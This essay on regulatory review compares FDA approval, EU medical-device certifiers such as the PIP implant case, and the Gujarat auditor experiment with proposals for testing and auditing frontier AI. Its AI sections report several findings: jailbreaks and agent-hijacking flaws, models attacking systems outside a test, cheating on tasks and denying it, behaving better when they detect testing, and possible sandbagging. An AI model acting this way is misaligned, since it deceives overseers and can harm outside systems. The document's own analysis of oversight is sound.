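The FDA has two main routes for reviewing medical devices. Full premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, usually requires clinical trials. For the other route, 510(k) clearance, the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, usually without a trial. The US Supreme Court noted in 1996 that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on a full approval and 20 on a 510(k) clearance.

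The older device may itself have reached the market because it resembled an even older one, and so on back to devices sold before 1976, which nobody had reviewed. The chain can also include a device that failed. Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen, a mesh sling for incontinence, in 1999. By then a rival, Ethicon, had won clearance for its own sling by comparing it with ProteGen, and other makers later compared theirs with Ethicon's. DePuy's metal hip, which surgeons later had to remove from thousands of patients, also reached the market through 510(k).

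*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Diana Zuckerman and colleagues, 2011) examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered most serious, those in which the device could cause severe injury or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through 510(k), 21 (19%) had come through full approval, and 8 had been exempt from review. It concluded that the FDA was using 510(k), the weaker route, for devices that could kill people.

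That conclusion is reasonable, but the percentages do not show that 510(k) devices are more dangerous. The FDA was clearing about 3,000 devices a year through 510(k) and fully approving only a few dozen. That works out to roughly one serious recall for every 200 clearances and one for every ten full approvals. Ralph Hall, a law professor who studied the same years, also put the figure for 510(k) below one in 200, and attributed most of the recalls to problems that arose after review, such as manufacturing faults. However, this comparison is unfair to full approval, because fully approved devices include heart valves and defibrillators, whose failures are much more likely to be deadly.

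In a better comparison, published in the BMJ, Thomas Hwang and colleagues (2016) followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that European certifiers had approved between 2005 and 2010. The EU's private certifiers, called notified bodies, generally asked for evidence that a device was safe and performed as intended, while the FDA also wanted evidence that high-risk devices helped patients. Of the 232 devices that reached Europe first or never reached the US, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of the 77 that reached the US first. After adjusting for differences such as the type of device, they estimated that the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high in the first group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

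Companies chose where to apply first, and those with weak evidence had good reason to choose Europe. The study therefore can't show whether American review made devices safer by forcing companies to improve them or simply kept the worst ones away. Either effect would count in favour of the review.

### Aducanumab

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, went through every step of the process, and the FDA approved it against its advisers' recommendation. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In 2015 Biogen began two identically designed phase 3 trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 patients in each. Patients received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo for 78 weeks. The endpoint was the change in a patient's score on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning.

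In March 2019 an interim analysis suggested that neither trial would succeed. Biogen stopped both and lost about $18 billion of market value in a day. Seven months later it announced that, with more data, EMERGE had succeeded. Patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% less than those on the placebo, a difference of 0.39 points, but in ENGAGE they had declined 2% more. Biogen attributed the different results to a protocol change that had raised the dose for some patients partway through, saying that fewer patients in ENGAGE had received the full dose for long enough. This was plausible, but Biogen had thought of it after seeing the results, and the normal way to test it would have been another trial.

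FDA staff and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee's meeting in November 2020. In it, the agency's neuroscience office assessed the evidence favourably, but the agency's statistician, Tristan Massie, strongly disagreed. The committee voted on whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

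In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway. It used accelerated approval, which allows a surrogate endpoint, a measurement "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The surrogate was the amount of amyloid on brain scans, which the drug had reduced in both trials. Billy Dunn, who ran the neuroscience office, had told the committee that the agency was not using amyloid in this way. In effect, the FDA changed the endpoint after the data were in, which it forbids companies to do. Three committee members resigned. Biogen's shares rose 38% in a day. The company priced the drug at $56,000 a year and had until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial.

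Most of the expected revenue never arrived. Some large hospitals refused to give the drug. In April 2022 CMS, the agency whose inspectors had examined Theranos, decided that if such drugs had only accelerated approval, Medicare would pay for them only in clinical trials. Medicare insures most older Americans, so this was in practice a second review. Biogen stopped selling Aduhelm in 2024 and abandoned the confirmatory trial, saying it wanted to use the money for other drugs.

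Several pressures favoured approval. Companies' fees pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's drug-review budget. A company owes the application fee even if the FDA rejects its drug, so the agency earns nothing extra by approving it. But Congress renews the fees every five years on terms, including review deadlines, that the agency first negotiates with the industry. The Alzheimer's Association, a patient group, also campaigned for approval. It had received about $1.4 million from Biogen and its partner Eisai since 2018, a tiny share of its income. Its members had a stronger motive, since they faced a fatal disease and had seen no new drug for it since 2003.

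The agency's closeness to Biogen seems to have mattered more. Congressional investigators counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between them in the year from July 2019, and found others that the FDA had not properly recorded. Frequent contact is normal in drug development and often helps companies design better trials. But the FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint document for the committee that was supposed to judge the evidence independently, which was much less normal.

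The FDA's defenders say that Congress created accelerated approval for cases like this one, and later evidence partly supports them. Lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27%, or 0.45 points, in a trial of about 1,800 patients, and won full approval in 2023. So amyloid may have been a reasonable surrogate. But nobody has established that aducanumab worked, and about 40% of patients on its high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, mostly without symptoms.

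### The cost of delay

A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and keep a useful drug from patients. The FDA has a stronger incentive to avoid approving a harmful drug, because its victims can be identified and may testify before Congress, while people who die waiting for a drug rarely know that it would have saved them. The agency's most famous reviewer, Frances Kelsey, earned her reputation by refusing to approve thalidomide, which harmed more than 10,000 babies in other countries. In 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

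Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) tried to compare the two errors by studying what happened after 1992, when user fees allowed the FDA to hire more reviewers and work faster. They estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from earlier access. Even on extreme assumptions, patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and makers later withdrew for safety reasons. The result depends on how much good one thinks the average new drug does, but it suggests that a regulator should explicitly count the harm from delay, and that some of the delay came from a shortage of staff rather than careful science. In 2020 the FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine three weeks after the application, having told companies in advance what evidence it wanted.

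### Testing AI models before release

The British and American governments test some frontier models before release, but neither has an approval process like the one for drugs. The UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of a government department, tests new models because companies let it. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and that it had renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out the centre's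 duties.

Both bodies measure whether a model could help someone hack computers or make biological or chemical weapons, and both try to defeat its safeguards. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that government testers had found several ways past the filters meant to stop its models from helping with weapons. One was a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works on almost any forbidden question. Anthropic rebuilt part of the system in response.

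Tests can also reveal what a model does without any attacker. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test of an OpenAI model. The testers asked the model to complete a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it attacked systems outside the exercise. It did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers used a simulation and switched off the filters that block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts but doesn't measure how often customers would see an attack succeed.

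The testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its tests. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and resumed most testing about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

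Neither body can stop a company from releasing a model that did badly in testing. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported in November 2026 that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, had got detailed attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four makers had testing agreements with the US centre. The centre's testers may have missed the weaknesses, or they may have reported them and the companies released the models anyway.

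Companies can also stop cooperating. In September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that neither company would give the UK institute access to its new models. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The US government's testing framework may be part of the reason. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, but outsiders can't tell because the framework is secret.

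The US centre has become less useful to outsiders too. Officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In November it was still not publishing and had no permanent leader. Two unnamed former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's and roughly what the FDA collects in fees for two drug applications. Its published findings could expose an inflated safety claim before release, but now that the findings are secret, investors and customers learn about a problem only if the company tells them.

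### What would an "FDA for AI" measure?

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for FDA-style approval of AI models (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He argued that a drug company has to persuade the FDA before it can sell anything, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least that much. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) gives a fuller account in Chinese. The idea is attractive because a company would not gain until it had proof, but it is difficult to decide what would count as proof.

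The FDA decides whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use, not whether the drug is safe in general. That use determines the outcome its trials must measure. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so a licence would probably have to be based on specific hazards instead. The company might have to show, for instance, that the model does not help a novice make a dangerous virus, and that it does not attack computers it was told to leave alone.

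A government test for one hazard should already exist. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls this the scaffolding for a mandatory regime, even though the order rules one out. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a company to train a model to pass, but it also prevents outside scientists from checking whether the benchmark is any good.

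Unlike drugs, AI models can act in ways that make an endpoint unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in one of the UK institute's studies cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A high score may therefore reflect cheating rather than skill. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual, so a low score for misbehaviour can be misleading too. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told testers it thought it was being tested.

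A control group is easier to arrange. To assess misuse, testers can compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, giving small groups up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The plans scored 25% on average with internet access alone and 63% with the model. The result was uncertain because each group had only around ten people, and a written plan is a surrogate endpoint, since planning an attack is easier than carrying one out. But a regulator could demand larger groups and set the passing score in advance.

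A regulator would naturally compare a model's own behaviour with that of an earlier model, as the UK institute did when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Like 510(k) clearance, this method can let small increases in risk add up. If a regulator allowed each new model to be up to 10% riskier than the last, the risk could be 2.6 times as high after ten releases, even though every model had passed. A fixed limit would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide where to set it.

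The dose would be the number of attempts, the computing time and the tools that a user gets. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts to obtain a dangerous answer. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no failure, while a user who makes 300 has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A licence would therefore have to limit the dose, and the company would have to enforce the limit, for example by closing the accounts of people who keep trying. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), anyone can run their own copy, so no one can enforce a limit.

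Rare failures are even harder to detect. If testers run 3,000 tasks and see no attack on an outside system, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that performed ten million such tasks a day might carry out 10,000 attacks daily. Drug trials have the same weakness, but most drugs take longer to reach use on that scale.

### Models that change every few weeks

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in late June 2026. By late September the UK institute was reporting on GPT-6 Astra, and by early October OpenAI's head of safety systems was discussing the weaknesses of GPT-6.1 Astra. A standard ten-month review of GPT-5.6 would have ended in April 2027, when few people would still have wanted it. If every change required a new review, companies would hold changes back for a few large releases, which would delay some safety fixes.

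Medical regulators already allow some products to change without a full new review. Makers of flu vaccines change the strains every year without repeating the full trials, because the manufacturing method stays the same. Since 2022, US law has let the maker of a medical device, including one that uses AI, submit a plan for future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without asking again. An AI regulator could similarly approve a company's testing method and review a model in full only when it crossed some threshold of capability or training. The company would then run most of the tests itself, so the regulator would need a way to check that it had run them honestly.

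A review before sale may also come too late. A drug mostly harms people who take it, but an AI company can use a powerful model in its own research and on its own computers for months before any customer sees it. A review that began when the company applied to sell the model would not cover that earlier use.

### Blocking models without a licensing law

The executive order of June 2, 2026 created only a voluntary scheme. A company may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and under section 3(c) nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified the likely gaps: developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

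Ten days later the Commerce Department nonetheless used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the US, and Anthropic disabled the models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and received approval for a broad launch on July 8.

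Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is an inference about OpenAI's motives, though a fairly convincing one. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, OpenAI said at the time that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". RANE also warned that the restrictions could hand Chinese rivals a victory. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that a White House with power over a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety, including over what models may output.

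The government withheld the gain from Anthropic for about two and a half weeks, and part of it from OpenAI for 12 days. But its standard for Fable was much vaguer than the FDA's. The FDA tells companies in advance what evidence it wants and usually publishes its reasons for approving a drug. When access to Fable returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). The administration finalised its voluntary framework in early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but had still not published it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing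 Framework*). An investor who hears that a model has passed therefore learns that officials did not object, but not which of the company's claims they tested.

A permanent system would probably need Congress. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit scheme that had no plausible basis in statute. Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). The proposals differ mainly in who would do the checking and when:

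- A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. This could work after release, when the company has already collected much of the gain.
- Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
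- Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* expected the industry and the administration to favour a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision.
- *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have government agencies define hazard levels, as they do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and place independent examiners inside companies.

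The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal the advocacy group published on December 4, 2026, is the closest to drug approval. It would require independent safety testing before anyone, including the company that built it, used or deployed a dangerous system, and it would ban the most dangerous systems. No federal law currently requires even a risk evaluation before release.

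## Certifiers chosen and paid by the manufacturer

A law that requires independent testing must also settle who hires the tester. Since the 1990s, the EU has let medical device manufacturers choose their own certifiers. To sell a pacemaker or a hip implant there, a company needs a certificate from a notified body, one of these private certifiers, which it picks and pays itself.

### How a notified body works

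The manufacturer asks one or more notified bodies for a quotation and signs a contract with one. It then submits its design documents, its evidence of safety, and a description of its quality system (how it buys materials, makes the device and handles complaints). The notified body reviews the documents, visits the factory and decides whether to issue a certificate. With a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. The notified body then returns for periodic surveillance visits. Makers of the lowest-risk devices don't use a notified body and instead declare for themselves that they comply.

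Each notified body answers to the authorities of the country where it is based, which can restrict or withdraw its authorisation. But its certificates are valid everywhere in the EU, so a French manufacturer can go to a German or a Slovak body. A single lax body or national authority can therefore let a dangerous device into every EU country. *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012) reported that speakers in a US Congress debate had variously described the European system as slick and efficient and as opaque and patchy.

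Certifiers face an incentive similar to manufacturers'. Suppose a client is worth €1 million to a certifier over ten years and will leave if it fails the review. If wrongly approving the device would cost the certifier €5 million if exposed, leniency pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. A good reputation could offset this if hospitals and patients avoided devices certified by lenient bodies. But the only sign of who certified a device is a four-digit number beside the CE mark, which few patients would think to look up.

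### The PIP breast implants

Jean-Claude Mas founded Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) in the south of France in 1991. PIP told its notified body, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, that it filled its breast implants with medical-grade silicone from Nusil, an American supplier. But it filled most of them with a gel it mixed itself from much cheaper industrial silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*.

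TÜV visited PIP eight times in about ten years and announced every visit. Mas told police that he had about ten days' notice, which his staff used to hide the industrial silicone and the documents that mentioned it. The EU's rules required TÜV to examine PIP's design documents and quality system and to visit periodically. They allowed but did not require unannounced visits and product tests, and TÜV did neither. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* maintains that TÜV's job was to verify PIP's procedures, "not to test the final products", and that PIP systematically concealed the evidence.

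By 2009 French surgeons were reporting that PIP's implants ruptured unusually often. In March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines agency went to the factory and found containers of industrial silicone. Like the inspectors who returned to Theranos in 2015, they had a specific suspicion, and PIP could not replace them with more lenient inspectors. The agency took the implants off the market within weeks, and TÜV suspended PIP's certificates. A British expert group estimated in 2012 that 15–30% of PIP implants ruptured within ten years, compared with 10–14% of other brands' implants. It found no evidence that the gel caused long-term illness.

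PIP went bankrupt, and its insurance covered only women who had surgery in France, so many women sued TÜV. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable to six distributors and about 1,700 women, and ordered it to pay each woman about $3,300. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in July 2015, so the women had to repay the money, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported.

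In February 2017 the European Court of Justice, answering questions from a German court, held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to do everything necessary to find out. Taylor Wessing (2017), a law firm, pointed out that national courts would still decide who was liable, and that their rules differed. That June, Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim because it found that TÜV had had no reason for suspicion.

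France's Court of Cassation was stricter, and in October 2018 it overturned a 2015 ruling in TÜV's favor. TÜV's French subsidiary had said that it checked PIP's raw-material records. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) reports that the court thought further investigation might have shown that PIP was buying far too little Nusil gel for the number of implants it sold. This check needs only arithmetic. If a factory sells 100,000 implants of 300 grams each, it needs 30 tonnes of gel, so a certifier should question invoices for only 8 tonnes.

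The Court of Cassation sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal, which held TÜV negligent in May 2021. In September 2018, the French courts had also recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud and made the criminal convictions of PIP's executives final, including a four-year sentence for Mas, according to Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018). The Paris ruling came eleven years after the fraud was discovered, so the threat of damages can't have had much effect on how TÜV behaved during its visits.

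### The undercover test of 2012

PIP had to deceive its certifier, but in 2012 the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested what would happen if a manufacturer submitted a device with a known flaw. Their reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese company with a new all-metal hip, the "Changi", which existed only on paper and was modelled on a hip already recalled worldwide for safety reasons. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), the reporters presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries.

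Certifiers in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave the hip provisional approval, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. One representative told the reporters that his organisation was on the manufacturers' side, not the patients', and the organisation's fee depended on whether the product passed. Two Turkish bodies offered to loosen their requirements to speed up the process, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes another part of the investigation, in which the reporters discussed an EU licence in an office block in Seoul.

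The hip had only provisional approval, and a final review might still have denied it a certificate. SGS, one of the certifiers, said that its technical review would have found the problem and that it would have refused a CE mark. That may well be true of SGS, but a manufacturer needs only one lenient certifier. If one in ten were lenient, a manufacturer that approached 14 at random would have a 77% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁴) of finding at least one. EU rules forbade a manufacturer to apply to two certifiers at once for the same device, but it could still ask several for quotations and note which seemed the most accommodating.

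### The 2017 regulation and its revision

The EU adopted stricter rules in 2017, although manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, known as notified bodies. Mezher (2017) writes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the PIP case heavily influenced the rules. Notified bodies now have to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years. For the riskiest devices, they also have to compare the materials a manufacturer bought with the devices it made, where appropriate, a check that could have exposed PIP. Experts from the European Commission and other EU countries help national authorities assess notified bodies. If a manufacturer withdraws an application before a decision, the notified body has to tell the others, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

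Every notified body had to apply for a new authorisation, and only about 20 had one when the rules took effect for most devices in May 2021. Manufacturers needed new certificates for thousands of products already on sale. The EU postponed its deadlines several times because the notified bodies could not keep up, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*, and some older devices now have until the end of 2028. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, reports that an official evaluation blamed the rules for unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. Gemmell (2026), in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, also describes inconsistent interpretation of the rules across countries. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, since it takes longer to examine evidence properly. But much of it came from changing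 the rules for every product at once with too few certifiers.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the EU's medical device rules. The revision would set deadlines for certifiers' assessments (Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic*, 2025), accept more kinds of clinical data (RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*), and reduce the role of notified bodies (Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro*, 2025). A separate draft regulation covers certifiers' price quotations and cost transparency (Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules*).

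In July 2026 TÜV-Verband, which represents the TÜV certifiers, warned in its statement *Medizinprodukte* that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced production checks. Certifiers would then often discover a defect only after somebody had raised a suspicion or a patient had been hurt. The association's members earn money from these checks, and it also complains that the reform endangers notified bodies' finances. The warning is still serious, because PIP got away with its fraud for years by preparing for announced visits.

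The European Parliament's health committee adopted a position in December 2026 that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reported in July that final negotiations between the EU's institutions could start around the end of the year.

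### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat compared the same auditors working for the factories they inspected and working for somebody else. The PIP and fake hip cases offer no such comparison, so they do not show how much difference it makes that the manufacturer pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

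By law, each plant had to hire an auditor every year to measure its air and water pollution and report to the regulator. The rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. They could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

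The researchers randomly put about half of the plants under a new system, which made four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
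- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To see how honest the ordinary audits were, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants under the old system. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, and 73% only just within it. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the ordinary auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. Under the new system, this share fell by 80%, to about 5%.

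Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution when the plant wasn't paying them. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the result.

Plants under the new system also became cleaner. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could easily have been chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% for plants just over the limit. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution where the regulator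 was likely to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues can't tell which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. Testing every combination would have taken 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few for a reliable answer. The changes also depend on one another. A fixed fee from a central fund does little good if a plant can still pick a lenient auditor, and nobody can pay auditors for accuracy without back-checks to measure it.

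Two comparisons provide hints about the separate effects. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked at an ordinary plant also reported more accurately at other ordinary plants. But neither comparison was randomised, and something else might have changed at the same time.

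The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might fade if plants or auditors found ways to collude with the engineers who did the back-checks. The researchers estimated the experiment's extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

### Four questions for any audit scheme

The Gujarat experiment suggests asking four questions about any audit scheme, including the laws that would require audits of AI companies.

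| Question | EU devices before 2017 | EU devices since 2017 | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Plant | Researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Plant | Central fund, flat fee |
| Who re-checks the work? | National authority | National authority, with foreign experts | Hardly anyone | Independent engineers, 20% of readings |
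| What does a bad audit cost the auditor? | Uncertain damages, many years later | Damages; more risk of losing authorisation | Loss of licence, mainly on paper | Up to a third of the fee, within the year |

The EU's reform mostly addressed the last two questions, while Gujarat's addressed all four. The EU's reform could still work, since the experiment can't rule out that back-checks and penalties produce most of the benefit by themselves. Even a modest rate of back-checks can strongly deter an auditor who cheats often. If each false reading independently has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who makes up ten readings has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that an engineer will re-measure at least one.

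Random assignment is harder to copy where auditors need months to understand a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning each auditor for several years, which would suit AI companies better than a new auditor each year. But there are few frontier AI companies, and an auditor's staff may hope to work for one of them later, which would give them a reason to be lenient even if a central fund paid for the audit.

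### From measuring smoke to judging risk

In Gujarat, two honest people who measured the same chimney in the same fortnight would get roughly the same number. If an auditor's readings were consistently lower than the engineers', the auditor was most likely cheating or careless. Honest evaluators should also get roughly the same AI benchmark scores, provided that the company gives them the model it sells and does not substitute another, as PIP did with its silicone.

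Judgements are different, because an expert who calls a model's risk low isn't necessarily biased if a second expert calls it moderate. Paying auditors a bonus for agreeing with the second opinion could even do harm, since the safest way to earn it would be to guess what most experts would say. An auditor with an unusual but correct worry would lose money by reporting it.

The temptation to please the client also seems to affect judgements. Credit ratings are judgements of risk, and the company being rated often pays for them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is what one would expect if fees influence judgement, but the study was not an experiment, and the companies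 that bring an agency the most business may differ in other ways.

Credit ratings are also easier to check than AI risk assessments. Companies default fairly often, so after a few years anyone can see whether an agency was too generous. Assessments of catastrophic AI risk can't be checked this way, because the catastrophes are meant never to happen, and a dangerous model may cause none by luck.

Regulators can still re-check how an auditor reached a judgement. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects a selection of financial audits each year to check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. In 2023 its staff found that 46% of the audits they inspected lacked enough evidence. The board picks many of these audits because they look risky, so the typical audit is probably better. A poorly supported opinion may also still be correct. For an AI audit,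 a second team could check which logs the auditor read, which tests it reran, and whether it followed up results that did not fit. This would catch an auditor who accepted PIP's raw-material records without comparing them with its sales, but not one who examined everything, asked sensible questions and was too optimistic.

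## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An auditor can examine an AI company's logs only if the company shares them, whereas FDA inspectors have a legal right to enter drug factories. A few AI companies have started to share their logs. In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic had publicly understated how much its research was speeding up, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's published report.

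### How an assessment runs

The evaluator and the company first sign a contract that settles what the evaluator will examine, who pays and what the evaluator may publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies usually draft these contracts case by case, and that the public rarely sees the terms. The contract also covers secrecy, because an evaluator may hold the secrets of several rivals at once. METR (2026) sorts such information into six levels of confidentiality. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

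The most basic form of access is the public interface that customers use. It lets an evaluator measure what a model does, much as investors at Google tested Theranos by buying a blood test. But the evaluator can't see which tests the company ran but didn't report, and the filters that block dangerous answers also hide what the model could do without them. Companies therefore sometimes provide a version with the filters off. They may also share the model's written reasoning or its internals (the weights, and the calculations inside the model as it answers), which can help show whether a model is doing badly on purpose. Documents and interviews show how the company made its decisions and whether the precautions in its policies are actually in place.

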